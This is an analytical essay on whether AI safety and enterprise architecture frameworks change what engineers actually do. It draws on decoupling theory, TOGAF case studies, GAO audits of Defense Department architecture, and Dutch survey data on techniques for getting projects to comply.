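# Do comprehensive AI safety frameworks change what engineering teams actually do?

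## What are these frameworks, and what would count as changing an engineer's work?

A framework, in business and engineering, is a general document that sets out what an organisation should consider, produce or decide across a whole field of work. Companies, governments and standards bodies have written many of them to try to make AI systems fair, transparent, accountable and safe. Frameworks are older in corporate IT, where companies have used them since at least the 1980s to plan all their systems together. In either field, a company can adopt a framework without its engineers changing how they work. So three questions need separate answers: did the company adopt the framework, did its engineers do what it prescribes, and did they do so because of the framework?

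### The kinds of framework

The older documents belong to enterprise architecture (EA), the practice of describing an organisation's business and IT together to plan changes to both. John Zachman, who worked in marketing at IBM, wrote an early one, *A Framework for Information Systems Architecture* (1987), which took a scheme of description from fields outside computing and applied it by analogy to information systems. Its present form is a grid for describing an enterprise. The six columns are the questions what, how, when, who, where and why, and the six rows run from identifying a thing to the working thing itself. Each of the 36 cells holds one kind of description. Zachman insisted in *About the Zachman Framework* (2008) that the grid is a structure and not a method. It does not specify where an architect should begin, or whether to do architecture at all.

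The Open Group Architecture Framework (TOGAF), the most widely used EA framework, does come with a method. Its core is the Architecture Development Method (ADM), a step-by-step procedure for producing an architecture. The standard also covers the documents that architects should produce and the governance of their work. It includes guidelines for adapting the ADM to different situations, according to *The TOGAF® Standard 10th Edition*, Josey and Hornford's (2025) pocket guide to the current edition. Members of The Open Group, an industry consortium, maintain TOGAF for professional architects. They based the first version, in 1995, on a US Department of Defense framework, according to The Open Group's *What is the TOGAF Standard?*

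Responsible AI frameworks are principles, guidelines, checklists and management standards meant to make AI systems fair, transparent, accountable and safe. The simplest are ethics principles, short lists of values that a company, government or professional body publishes for everyone who builds or uses AI. A typical list resembles the characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI RMF 1.0*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): reliable, safe, secure, accountable, transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. Engineers can learn from such a list which qualities matter, but not which tests to run.

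Management standards describe procedures in more detail. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after public drafts and workshops, for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop or use AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page now announces a revision. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish what a system is for and what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies, is a template for a company's whole system of managing AI. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, it requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, provide resources, and assess both risks and the consequences for individuals and society, including those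 of foreseeable misuse.

Frontier safety frameworks are the newest kind. Each is a policy that an AI lab publishes on how it will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published such policies by the time of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards should take effect. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model, such as a misuse filter, monitoring, or protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft.

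These documents differ widely in how much they require, which affects what it means to "use" one. Svyatoslav Kotusev, an enterprise architecture researcher and fierce critic of all the well-known frameworks in that field, remarks that "using" Zachman's grid doesn't commit an architect to doing anything in particular. The NIST framework is less loose, but its actions are explicitly not a checklist, and users may select the categories that suit their needs and resources. So a company that applies two categories and one that applies them all can both truthfully report that they use it. We can determine whether engineers did what a framework prescribes only if the framework, or some procedure drawn from it, prescribes specific actions.

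### Five levels of uptake

One rule that prescribes a specific action is to test a model before release for dangerous cyber ability, meaning the ability to help an attacker automate or strengthen attacks on computer systems. Ten of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover cyber offence. NIST's framework includes a more general version of the rule, that organisations should test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. A company can adopt the rule at any of five levels, each of which calls for different evidence.

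| Level of uptake | What it means for the cyber-testing rule | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework is announced | The company promises to test before release | A web page or policy document |
| Staff and procedures exist for it | Someone has the job of testing and a written plan to follow | A job title, a budget, a test plan |
| Engineers do the work | Engineers run the tests on the model that will go out, before it goes out | Dated test logs that identify the version of the model |
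| The results change decisions | A bad result leads managers to act differently | A delayed launch or an added safeguard, with a record tying it to the test |
| Harm falls | Attackers do less damage with the model's help | Fewer or milder incidents than in a fair comparison |

A company can reach one level without reaching the next. Its head of cyber testing may have no early access to the models. A log may record tests that engineers ran on an earlier version or finished a week after the launch, and in neither case did they follow the rule. Security engineers may also test every model out of professional habit at a company that has promised nothing.

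The effect on decisions is the hard one to observe. When tests find no dangerous ability in a model, it launches on schedule, just as it would have without testing. A long run of on-time launches is therefore consistent with either a binding rule or one that everyone ignores. The informative cases are those where tests do find a dangerous ability. If there are none, an investigator can look for a release gate, a point in development that work cannot pass until someone has made a specified check and someone has approved the result. The approvals leave a record even when the results are good, though if a gate has never stopped anything, its existence is weak evidence that it could.

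Harm is even harder to measure. Serious cyberattacks that use a given model may be rare, victims may not report them, and the number can fall because defenders improved their software or attackers switched to another company's model.

A framework is shelfware if it is announced or staffed but changes neither engineers' work nor decisions. The word first described software that was bought and never installed. Kotusev uses it for the piles of documents that enterprise architecture teams produced under TOGAF, and he maintains that in virtually all cases TOGAF now serves only as a label while architects plan by other means. His article is a polemic, and judging TOGAF's record requires firmer evidence than he offers there. But his account illustrates that shelfware can involve a great deal of labour, since the architects were busy producing documents that had no effect on the people who built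 the systems. Similarly, a lab's policy staff might write long risk reports that no model developer ever has to act on.

### Decoupling

The standard sociological explanation of why an organisation would go to this trouble comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They proposed that organisations adopt formal structures for legitimacy as well as efficiency. Earlier theorists had mostly followed Max Weber in supposing that companies and states build departments, job descriptions and procedures because these coordinate complicated work efficiently, but studies had repeatedly found people breaking the rules and leaving decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan argued that people come to regard certain offices and programmes, including safety programmes, as the proper, rational way to run things, and that an organisation without them looks negligent. Adopting them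 brings legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the work improves. They called the beliefs behind such structures "myths", meaning that people accept them without checking the results.

A general rule often fits a particular job badly. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in the room. An organisation that enforced every such rule would obstruct its own work, and one that inspected closely would only create a public record of its inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid these problems by decoupling, or keeping a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice. Managers delegate the work to professionals without monitoring it closely, state goals vaguely, and avoid collecting figures on outcomes. Hospitals, on this account, treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. Everyone assumes that everyone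 else is competent and acting in good faith.

Meyer and Rowan argued that none of this has to be fraudulent. Committed staff often work hard to get good results through informal arrangements that outsiders don't see. A lab could, in good faith, publish the cyber-testing rule, appoint someone to oversee it, and leave each model team to judge what testing the deadline allows.

They also expected the gap to be wider in some organisations than in others. Efficiency matters more, and structure stays closer to the work, when customers can inspect the product, as with cars. Organisations depend more on appearing to be run properly when their methods are uncertain and their output is hard to judge, as in schools, government offices and research and development units. An outsider can hardly judge the quality of a lab's safety testing from the finished model, so in this respect safety testing is much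 closer to schooling than to carmaking.

The 1977 article draws on other people's observations and contains no test of its own. Later researchers supplied cases. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed large US corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when firms were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control. One approved way to do so was to announce a share buyback programme. Some firms then bought the shares and others did not. Buybacks are an unusually clean case because it is clear whether a firm has bought the shares, though its motive is less clear. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded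 without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes just emerged, so a gap alone does not establish bad faith.

In all of these cases, nobody carries out the policy. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this policy–practice decoupling. They argued that focusing on it hides a more common and more consequential kind, means–ends decoupling, in which people do carry out the policy but the practice fails to serve its goal. They argued that growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies prescribe, even where nobody can tell whether it helps. They expected this to make internal structures ever more complicated, keep organisations in perpetual reform, and draw resources away from their core goals.

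For the cyber rule, policy–practice decoupling means that engineers don't run the promised test, or run it too late. Means–ends decoupling means that they run it on time before every release, but it misses what an attacker could get out of the model, perhaps because they gave the model no tools or too few attempts. METR found that only seven of the twelve policies state an intention to bring out a model's full capability during testing. Perfect test logs would be enough to check for the first kind of decoupling but not the second.

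### The problem of cause

Even if the logs are complete, the tests are good, and a launch has slipped by a month after a bad result, the framework may have had little to do with it. A bank that buys the model may have demanded the tests. The company may have had an embarrassing break-in the year before. Its security staff may always have worked this way, in which case the company wrote down an existing habit as policy.

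AI safety frameworks have become hard to separate from the law. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. A lab that follows its own framework under such a statute may do so because of the framework, the statute or both, and its test logs would look the same in each case.

Saying that a framework caused a change means that engineers would have worked differently without it. Nobody observes that alternative directly, so researchers have to estimate it, and for AI they have barely begun. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring how AI standards affect innovation and trust. Lane proposed tracing how inputs and activities lead to outputs, outcomes and goals, measuring before and after the standard,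 finding a comparison group that the standard did not affect, and controlling for other changes over the same period. NIST has not yet done this for its own framework. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left evaluation to its future activities and encouraged users to check for themselves whether their risk management had improved.

Surveys of adoption are much cheaper, and most of the impressive percentages come from them. A manager typically reports whether the organisation uses a given framework. A study of a different management tool, the strategic plan, shows what such an answer can hide. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofit organisations around San Francisco and asked, "Do you produce a strategy or planning document?" Ninety-three, or 46 per cent, had a plan or were writing their first, and an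 adoption survey would have recorded only that figure.

The researchers then asked what had happened to the plans, and could classify 80 of them. In 24 organisations, the plan had not changed daily routines. One leader could not find it, another called it a doorstop, and a third recalled "a lot of numbers in there that no one ever really measured". In 49 organisations, planning had changed regular work. These judgements were hard to make (two coders agreed on 74 per cent of a sample) and relied on leaders' own accounts. Still, asking only whether an organisation had a plan would not have separated the plans that were used from those that were not. A change in routines does not by itself show that clients were better served.

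The same interviews show why adoption figures can't establish cause. In 71 of the 80 cases, leaders gave reasons that Bromley and colleagues classed as opportunistic, typically that a funder wanted to see a plan. The organisations with plans were also larger than those without, with more paid staff, more managerial training among their leaders and more varied funding. If they had turned out to be better run, anyone relying on a survey would have credited the plan, though size and money may have been the reason. The same problem applies to AI companies, because those with the resources to adopt a framework are likely to be those that could afford safety engineers anyway.

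A better questionnaire, one that asked engineers what they tested last month, would give a more accurate picture of their work but wouldn't show whether a framework had changed it. To judge that, it is most useful to know whether testing began before or after the policy, whether teams outside the policy's scope test less, whether a threshold appears in the written reasons for a delay, and whether the work stopped when the company dropped the rule.

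## What happened when organisations adopted enterprise architecture frameworks?

Enterprise architecture frameworks have existed long enough for researchers and auditors to compare what the frameworks prescribe with what organisations do. The comparison is easiest for TOGAF, because it prescribes both a sequence of work and a set of documents, and outsiders can check for both.

### What TOGAF prescribes

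In TOGAF's Architecture Development Method (ADM), an architecture team first prepares the organisation for the work and agrees on a broad vision of the change. It then describes the business, the data and applications, and the technology, each as it is now and as it should become, and lists the gaps. The team turns the gaps into projects, puts them in order, oversees the people who build them, and starts another round when circumstances change. A second part of TOGAF, the architecture content framework, specifies the documents this work should produce. A third, the enterprise continuum, is a scheme for sorting reusable designs from the most general to those specific to one organisation. The 2011 edition, version 9.1, runs to about 700 pages.

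TOGAF has the same basic logic as rival frameworks. Kotusev (2018), in *TOGAF-based Enterprise Architecture Practice*, found the same five steps in more than a dozen published methods and traced them to a 1992 book by Spewak and Hill. An organisation documents its whole current state, describes the whole future state it wants, analyses the gaps between them, draws up a roadmap, and carries it out. A retailer that followed these steps exactly would describe every system it owned, from the tills to the payroll, before deciding which to replace first.

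### Claimed use and observed use

The Open Group, which sells TOGAF certificates, has claimed that 80 per cent of the Global 50 and 60 per cent of the Fortune 500 use TOGAF. These figures have not been independently checked. In an opinion article written when about 52,000 people were certified, Kotusev estimated that The Open Group had earned at least $23 million from certification alone. By 2018, more than 75,000 people held certificates, and industry surveys have found TOGAF to be the most widely used EA method. There is little doubt that many companies announced that they were adopting TOGAF and had staff trained in it, but a certificate is evidence only that someone studied it.

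Researchers who looked at the work itself found much less of TOGAF in it. Buckl and colleagues surveyed 18 companies in 2009 and, by Kotusev's account, found none that used an EA framework without adapting it. This doesn't show how much they changed, since a company that dropped one template and a company that dropped everything would both count as having adapted. Other studies he cites give a better idea. Haki and colleagues wrote in 2012 that "very few" companies follow the steps that EA methods prescribe. Smith and colleagues described an organisation that "used" TOGAF but followed neither the ADM nor the content framework. Anderson and colleagues had expected a method they could follow, but reported in 2009 that working through the ADM in order "ceased to make sense" as their project went on.

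Kotusev has observed more than two dozen Australian and international companies, including two on The Open Group's official list of users. He wrote in the opinion article that he had never seen or heard of anyone following the ADM "in any real sense". Architects typically kept 8 to 12 kinds of document, which hardly overlapped with those in the content framework. The article gives no company-by-company evidence for this, but his 2018 case study gives the details for a single organisation.

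### One university's version of TOGAF

The organisation was a large Australian university with about 500 IT staff and more than 200 applications. Kotusev changed its name and some of the figures to keep it anonymous. It employed 20 architects, most of whom held TOGAF certificates, and its director of architecture called TOGAF the key framework they used. Kotusev held nine interviews, three with the director and the rest with a solution architect (who designs individual projects), a project manager, a business analyst and other staff. He also analysed more than 200 architecture documents and checked them against what the interviewees said about how the documents were used. He then went through TOGAF's main recommendations one by one.

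| TOGAF's recommendation | What the university did |
|---|---|
| Four domains: business, data, applications, technology | Adopted with changes, plus two more domains (client computing and security) |
| The ADM | Not adopted; five processes of its own, from identifying a need to building the system |
| Architecture content framework | Not adopted; ten kinds of document of its own |
| Enterprise continuum | Not adopted; nothing similar in its place |
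| Reference models | Partly adopted, as a list of technologies that projects should use |
| Architecture capability framework (how to run an architecture team) | Not adopted; its own governance and maturity models |
| Terminology | Not adopted, though some architects spoke of "building blocks" |
| Other recommendations | Some adopted: architecture principles and patterns |

The director told Kotusev, "we do not use very much of TOGAF at all". The solution architect, who was TOGAF-certified, said that anyone who followed it too rigidly would never get anything done.

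The university planned project by project instead of planning the whole enterprise before building. Five engagement managers visited the business units and asked what systems they needed. Solution architects sketched each proposed project in enough detail to estimate its cost, and once a year a committee of senior executives chose which to fund. The committee left many of them unfunded. For the funded projects, solution architects wrote detailed designs, enterprise architects reviewed them, and the builders worked from the approved versions. So architecture shaped what engineers built at this university, but hardly any of the procedure came from TOGAF.

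Kotusev concluded that none of the recommendations specific to TOGAF had proved useful. The recommendations that the university kept predate TOGAF. The PRISM framework separated the four domains in 1986, and architecture principles and technology reference models are also older than TOGAF.

Kotusev's evidence is strong on what the university did. The documents matched what the staff said, and the director had no obvious reason to understate his use of a framework he called key. The evidence on whether TOGAF was useful is weaker. Kotusev's list of interviewees includes none of the four enterprise architects, who worked on the organisation-wide plans that TOGAF is mainly about. Also, an idea can be older than TOGAF and still have reached this university through it. The director said that the division into domains followed TOGAF's approach, so the architects may have learned that older idea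 from TOGAF. The interviews don't establish whether they would have found it elsewhere, so they don't show whether TOGAF caused the architects to use it.

### TAFIM and the US Defense Department

The first version of TOGAF was based on the Technical Architecture Framework for Information Management (TAFIM), a Defense Department framework that the department later cancelled. Kotusev quotes Perks and Beveridge, who wrote in 2003 that TAFIM required a lot of time and money, that architectures were nearly obsolete before they were finished, and that business readers normally couldn't understand them. He asks how TOGAF can represent best practice when it was based on a failed framework. TOGAF's origin alone is weak evidence against it, since The Open Group could have fixed the faults, but Kotusev says the core of TOGAF has hardly changed since 1995.

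The Defense Department began again in 2001, with an architecture for the business systems that handle work such as accounting, purchasing, logistics and personnel. It had about 4,200 of these systems, many doing the same job as others. The architecture's documents were based on the Department of Defense Architecture Framework (DoDAF), which sorts descriptions into operational, systems and technical views. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed the effort since then in a series of reports under one title. GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2005) found that the department had spent almost four years and about $318 million without getting an effective architecture programme. The latest releases of the architecture contained no description of the current systems and no transition plan. One of the bodies in charge had met four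 times in four years. Officials admitted that the programme had concentrated on producing as many documents as possible in a set time, and said they would aim for better ones.

GAO credited the department with "important progress" on the basic documents later that year. But in 2012 GAO found that the architecture had still not led to a streamlined set of systems. By the time of GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2013), the cost had reached at least $379 million over more than ten years, and the department still had only a limited ability to use the architecture to steer its investments.

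The department did have a powerful release gate on paper. Under a 2005 defence act, it may not commit money to a business system costing more than $1 million unless officials certify that the system complies with the architecture and that the business process it will serve has been suitably redesigned. For fiscal year 2013, the department certified more than 1,200 systems, with about $6.8 billion in funding. GAO found that programmes were asserting their own compliance and that the department had not checked the assertions for individual systems. By the department's count, only about 41 per cent of the systems had undergone the required process redesign. A year later, officials said that only two systems lacked complete declarations of redesign. Hundreds of programmes may have redesigned their processes in the meantime, but more diligent form-filling would have produced the same improvement,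 because the later figure counts declarations.

GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2015) reports a survey of all 24 portfolio managers in the Army, Navy and Air Force, who oversee groups of business systems. Half said that the department's enterprise architecture was effective in helping it comply with the law, but only three said that it was effective in constraining which systems were built, one of its main purposes. Seventeen said that it had done less than a "moderate" amount, if anything, to reduce the number of applications. One described it as a standalone effort that did not drive portfolio management. Fifteen considered the department's process redesign effective in streamlining work, so the managers were not simply hostile to initiatives from headquarters. The survey recorded managers' opinions and did not include the engineers who built the systems.

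The architecture did change some decisions. Department officials told GAO that they had turned down two proposed systems partly because architecture reviews showed that existing systems could already do the job. One portfolio manager credited a shared military housing system that replaced several others with saving $10 million a year, and another reported saving $11.5 million by retiring 48 systems. This is more than Kotusev found TOGAF had achieved at the university, but these are few changes for a department that was spending about $10 billion a year on some 2,200 business systems.

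GAO and Kotusev explain this record differently. GAO, which has long promoted enterprise architecture, blamed poor management: committees without authority, no measurable goals, and no plan for finding skilled staff. It recommended a more complete architecture under firmer control. Kotusev counts the same $318 million as evidence that DoDAF does not work. The later history doesn't fully support either explanation. Most of the department's portfolio managers still saw little benefit after it acquired a legal mandate, review boards and a transition plan, so weak authority can't have been the only problem. But by 2015 the department had fully implemented only 5 of the 16 recommendations GAO had made since 2011, so GAO's remedy remains partly untried. In April 2026 the department published a guidebook on how to develop and apply the architecture, and in August GAO still listed its 2015 recommendation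 as partially addressed.

### The federal programme

Civilian agencies had similar obligations. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 required every agency's chief information officer to develop an IT architecture. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later interpreted this to mean an enterprise architecture. A council of these officers published the Federal Enterprise Architecture Framework (FEAF) in 1999 to give agencies a common structure. In 2002, OMB started a government-wide programme to find duplicate investments and opportunities for agencies to share systems.

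OMB's self-assessment scheme distinguished between completing an architecture, using it and getting results from it. In August 2009, two months after issuing a new version of the scheme, OMB stopped requiring agencies to submit the assessments, in order to reduce paperwork. GAO's *Organizational Transformation* (2012) examined whether 27 major agencies were measuring the results of their architectures. Twenty-six had fully defined what their architecture was for, but only three had a complete method for measuring whether it worked. Five had measured any outcomes, and only the US Agency for International Development (USAID) did so regularly.

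Sixteen years after the act, most agencies could not say whether their architectures had achieved anything, but this isn't evidence that the architectures failed. The agencies blamed a lack of guidance from OMB, although Meyer and Rowan would have expected organisations to avoid collecting figures on results.

Some agencies did report benefits, and their reports are the best evidence from government in the frameworks' favour. The Interior Department reported at least $80 million in benefits from combining software licences and hardware purchases. The Defense Department reported saving $179 million over three years by streamlining the Navy's business operations and retiring old systems. Three other agencies reported a total of $49 million in benefits. According to the trade magazine CIO, USAID reported saving $12.3 million by moving separate personnel systems to one shared centre, in line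 with its architecture plan.

The sums are small beside federal IT spending of at least $75 billion in 2012 alone. It is also unclear how much the architectures contributed. The Agriculture Department's savings came from moving 120,000 email users to a cloud service, and the Department of Health and Human Services' savings came from a new telecommunications contract. Many organisations have made such changes without an enterprise architecture. An architecture could help an agency notice the opportunity, but without a comparison we can't tell how often it did. Twelve further agencies claimed financial benefits but could not document them.

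### Why the documents had so little effect

The documents often go out of date. The first of the five steps is to describe the organisation's systems, and a large organisation keeps changing them while the architects work. By the time the architects finish, parts of the description are wrong, and they must either start again or publish it anyway. Perks and Beveridge made this complaint about TAFIM. The Defense Department tried to avoid the problem by releasing its later architecture in successive versions, but 18 of the 24 portfolio managers told GAO that frequent changes to the architecture were at least a moderate challenge. A team that needs three years to build a system can't easily comply with an architecture that changes several times in that period.

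Architects also struggle to find the right level of detail. An executive choosing between two projects may need a single page, while an engineer connecting a new system to an old one needs exact definitions of the data that pass between them. A document written for both readers is often useful to neither. Some Defense Department managers complained that the architecture was overwhelming to review, and half of them said it contained too little detail. At the university, the director thought the ADM was more suitable for designing individual projects than for planning the whole enterprise. An engagement manager there said he would never put business customers in front of architects "because they will confuse the hell out of them". The university responded by writing roadmaps for talking with business units, one-page diagrams for architects, and detailed designs for builders.

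Even an accurate and readable plan has no effect if it reaches people when they aren't deciding anything. Kotusev lists isolation from normal organisational processes among the usual problems of companies that follow EA methods closely. At the Defense Department, one manager said the architecture was not integrated with the department's activities during the rest of the year. Another suggested that programmes consult it while they were still comparing alternatives, because a duplicate system is easier to stop before people rely on it. The university devised its own reviews and made them part of its yearly funding round and each project's design, so they were hard to ignore.

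These difficulties are older than TOGAF. At the end of the 1960s, IBM introduced Business Systems Planning, another step-by-step method for designing a company's systems from a comprehensive description of the business, and consultants produced many variants. In 1992, Goodhue and colleagues studied nine organisations that had tried this kind of planning and, as Kotusev quotes them, concluded that the results supported "a fundamental rethinking". The repeated failures suggest that the problem lies less in any one framework than in their shared approach of describing the whole business before making changes.

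### The quoted failure rates

Critics of enterprise architecture often quote high failure rates. Kotusev cites four: 40 per cent of companies fail to get the benefits they hoped for according to Zink (2009), 66 per cent according to Roeleven (2010), 80 per cent according to DiGirolamo (2009), and more than 90 per cent according to Jacobson (2007). He doesn't report how any of these rates were calculated, which companies they covered, or how failure was defined. The rates differ so widely that they probably don't measure the same thing. A company might count as a failure because it cancelled its programme, missed an ambitious target, or disappointed its managers. The rates also cover enterprise architecture as a whole, so they don't show how TOGAF's users fared compared with other companies.

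Another figure, that over 40 per cent of government programmes "will be terminated by 2012 due to poor execution", appears in *Enterprise Architecture Models and Capabilities as a Strategic Domain* (Vakkilainen, 2024), a Finnish master's thesis. The claim is worded as a forecast. The thesis takes it from a 2012 paper and repeats it twelve years after the deadline without reporting whether it came true. None of these rates is useful evidence for judging the frameworks. The studies of what particular organisations did are much better evidence, though they are fewer and cover fewer cases.

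### How well does the verdict on TOGAF hold up?

The case against TOGAF relies heavily on one researcher, Kotusev, who wrote the case study, the opinion articles and a review of 1,075 EA publications in which he found no real example of TOGAF's recommendations proving useful. He also chose which of other researchers' findings to cite. He acknowledges the case study's limits and calls it a first step, but elsewhere in the same article he argues that its main conclusions probably hold across the industry.

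Kotusev's best argument for generalising is his literature review. Companies may have succeeded with TOGAF without publishing the details, but the Open Group has a strong incentive to publicise such successes, and when Anderson and colleagues, who were members, asked it for worked examples, they got none. Kotusev objects only to the frameworks, and accepts research finding that enterprise architecture itself contributes to the success of large companies.

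Users have given TOGAF better reviews. Vakkilainen reproduces satisfaction ratings for five frameworks from a 2013 study by Cameron and McMillan, on a scale from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). TOGAF scored 4 on six of the eleven criteria, including completeness of process and flexibility. Zachman's grid scored 4 as a guide to classification but 1 for completeness of process, as expected, since it has no method. These ratings are compatible with Kotusev's findings, because an architect can admire a complete process without following it. TOGAF also scored only 2 for governance support, below DoDAF and the federal framework, and this is the criterion closest to whether a framework helps architects get projects to comply.

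TOGAF's defenders reply that nobody was supposed to follow it literally. The university's solution architect had heard this from his TOGAF instructor, who told the class to modify the framework, strike out whatever they didn't do, and call the result their version of TOGAF. A bank and a university have different needs, so each can reasonably adapt the framework and still be using it. But if users may strike out anything, any organisation can count as using TOGAF, and the claim that 60 per cent of the Fortune 500 use it is no evidence of how those companies work.

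The defence would be stronger if TOGAF still specified a minimum. Version 9 classed the phases of the ADM and the documents it prescribes as core or mandated parts, without which the framework "would not be recognisably TOGAF". By that standard, neither the university nor any company Kotusev had observed used TOGAF. Version 9.1 removed the classification. Kotusev also complains that version 9.1 advises organisations to adapt the method without explaining how. The current edition includes guidelines for adapting the ADM, but his fieldwork cannot show whether architects find them any more useful.

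A more modest defence of TOGAF is that it gives architects a shared vocabulary, which could be a benefit that a comparison of prescriptions and practice would miss. Many of the university's solution architects were contractors, and common terms might help such newcomers settle in quickly. Even Kotusev allows that TOGAF can serve as a "dictionary" in which architects occasionally find something useful. However, the university had made up its own names for most of its documents, roles and processes, so its certified architects had to learn a local vocabulary anyway. The benefit may be larger elsewhere, but better communication among architects would not mean that engineers build systems any differently.

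## Which methods got projects to follow architecture rules?

The university that set aside nearly all of TOGAF still had its own architecture rules, and its architects checked projects against them. Many large organisations practise architecture in a similar way. The best evidence on what makes projects comply comes from Kotusev's account of the university's reviews and a Dutch survey of people who write or apply architecture rules.

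### How the university reviewed a project

Suppose a science faculty wants a new system for booking laboratories. (The example is invented, but Kotusev describes the steps.) An engagement manager and the head of the faculty go through its roadmap, which shows the systems it already has, those under construction, those approved for later, and those it would like. They may find that the faculty already owns something suitable. One engagement manager said that half of the customers did not realise they had half of their applications.

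If the faculty still needs a new system, a solution consultant collects the main requirements. A solution architect then writes a conceptual architecture, a 20-to-40-page document that describes the design options in enough detail to estimate cost and time. The architect picks from a list of technologies that projects should use, and consults one-page diagrams of how the existing systems connect. The enterprise architects for each domain involved, such as data or infrastructure, must approve the document.

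Once the faculty has accepted the estimate, the proposal enters the yearly funding round. The steering committee judges it partly against a model of the university's capabilities and 20 "maxims", or very general principles. One maxim is to prefer systems that the whole university can use over similar ones built for a single area, so the committee might be reluctant to fund a booking system for one faculty. If the committee funds the proposal, a business analyst collects detailed requirements and the solution architect writes a solution design of 40 to 80 pages. The design has to comply with more specific rules, for example that applications must exchange data through services instead of connecting to each other directly. The enterprise architects review the project again, and the developers start from the approved design.

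A project therefore passed two release gates run by architects, with a funding decision in between, before anyone built anything. The process was expensive and wasted the architects' work on proposals that weren't funded. Solution architects also had too little time, which caused major bottlenecks. Business units could pay for small projects themselves, and 10 to 20 per cent of projects avoided the committee this way.

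Kotusev counted about 150 approved solution designs over two years, but he doesn't report how many designs the enterprise architects sent back or whether developers built what the designs specified. We know from his study that the reviews took place and what they examined, but not how much they improved compliance.

### Ten techniques compared

Foorthuis, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2011), in *On course, but not there yet*, tried to measure compliance across many organisations. They emailed staff and contacts of IT companies and advertised at two architecture conferences in the Netherlands, reaching about 2,500 people. They received 293 valid responses from people in 116 organisations. Of the respondents, 107 wrote architecture rules, 109 had to apply them, and 65 did both. Only eight worked as developers or programmers.

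The respondents reported how often their organisation used each of ten techniques for getting projects to comply. They also rated how often projects that were supposed to follow the architecture did so, and 65 per cent of those who answered chose "frequently" or "always". Considered individually, eight of the ten techniques were associated with higher compliance, all except formal approval of the architecture and financial incentives.

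Organisations that use one technique tend to use others too, so the researchers ran a regression to estimate each technique's association with compliance while holding the others constant. The three techniques most strongly associated with compliance were, in order, assessing projects for compliance, managers promoting the architecture, and giving projects help with the rules. A model with these three had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit, from 0 to 1) of 0.69, which is very high for a survey. A different standard version of the same model gave only 0.43, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

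Foorthuis, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2020) analysed the same responses with another method in *A Theory Building Study of Enterprise Architecture Practices and Benefits*. The table combines their estimates with the first study's figures on how common each technique was. A coefficient of 0.3 means roughly that when use of a technique is one standard deviation higher, reported compliance tends to be 0.3 standard deviations higher.

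| Technique | Respondents reporting frequent or constant use | Association with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing projects for compliance | 59.2% | 0.315 |
| Managers promoting the architecture | 31.5% | 0.235 |
| Organised exchange of knowledge between architects and project staff | 37.9% | 0.111 |
| Help for projects in applying the rules | 41.5% | 0.052 (not significant) |
| Financial rewards or penalties | 6.2% | 0.043 (not significant) |
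| Organised exchange of knowledge among architects | 51.3% | 0.033 (not significant) |
| Document templates | 50.2% | 0.027 (not significant) |
| A start document that translates the rules for one project | 56.7% | −0.010 (not significant) |
| Linking the architecture to business goals | 66.2% | −0.052 (not significant) |
| Formal approval of the architecture by management | 79.6% (asked as yes or no) | −0.120 |

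Assessment ranked first in both analyses. In the first, respondents whose organisations "sometimes" assessed projects reported no better compliance than those whose organisations seldom or never did. Reported compliance was higher where organisations "frequently" assessed projects, and higher still where they "always" did. The first analysis gave only weak evidence for an effect of help. Estimated compliance was almost the same whether organisations never, sometimes or frequently gave help, and was higher only where they always gave it. At most 15 respondents were in that group, so it isn't surprising that the effect disappeared in the second analysis.

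Foorthuis and colleagues suspect that the figure for formal approval is negative because approval brings time-consuming procedures, or because people become complacent once a document has been signed. Another possible explanation is that managers approve architectures because projects have been ignoring them. Approval had no clear association with compliance until the researchers adjusted for the other techniques, so I would not conclude that it does harm. About four in five respondents worked under a formally approved architecture, but there is no sign that the approval itself made projects comply.

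Financial incentives were too rare for a fair test.

Organisations assessed projects for different purposes. Among respondents whose organisations did assessments, about half said one purpose was to decide whether a project could go ahead. Half mentioned making the project team aware of its deviations, and 29 per cent mentioned raising awareness of deviations after the project had ended. The researchers didn't compare these purposes, so we can't tell whether an assessment works because it can stop a project or because people dislike being caught breaking the rules. Foorthuis and colleagues cite a separate study of financial companies, by Schmidt and Buxmann (2011), which found that a formal review and approval process was the most important success factor and found only weak support for the value of architecture documents.

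### Who gained from compliance

Respondents who reported higher compliance also had a higher opinion of enterprise architecture. The association was strongest for their general opinion (a pseudo-R² of 0.27) and weaker for specific benefits to the whole organisation, such as standardising systems (0.18), pursuing enterprise-wide goals (0.17) and fitting IT to the business (0.16).

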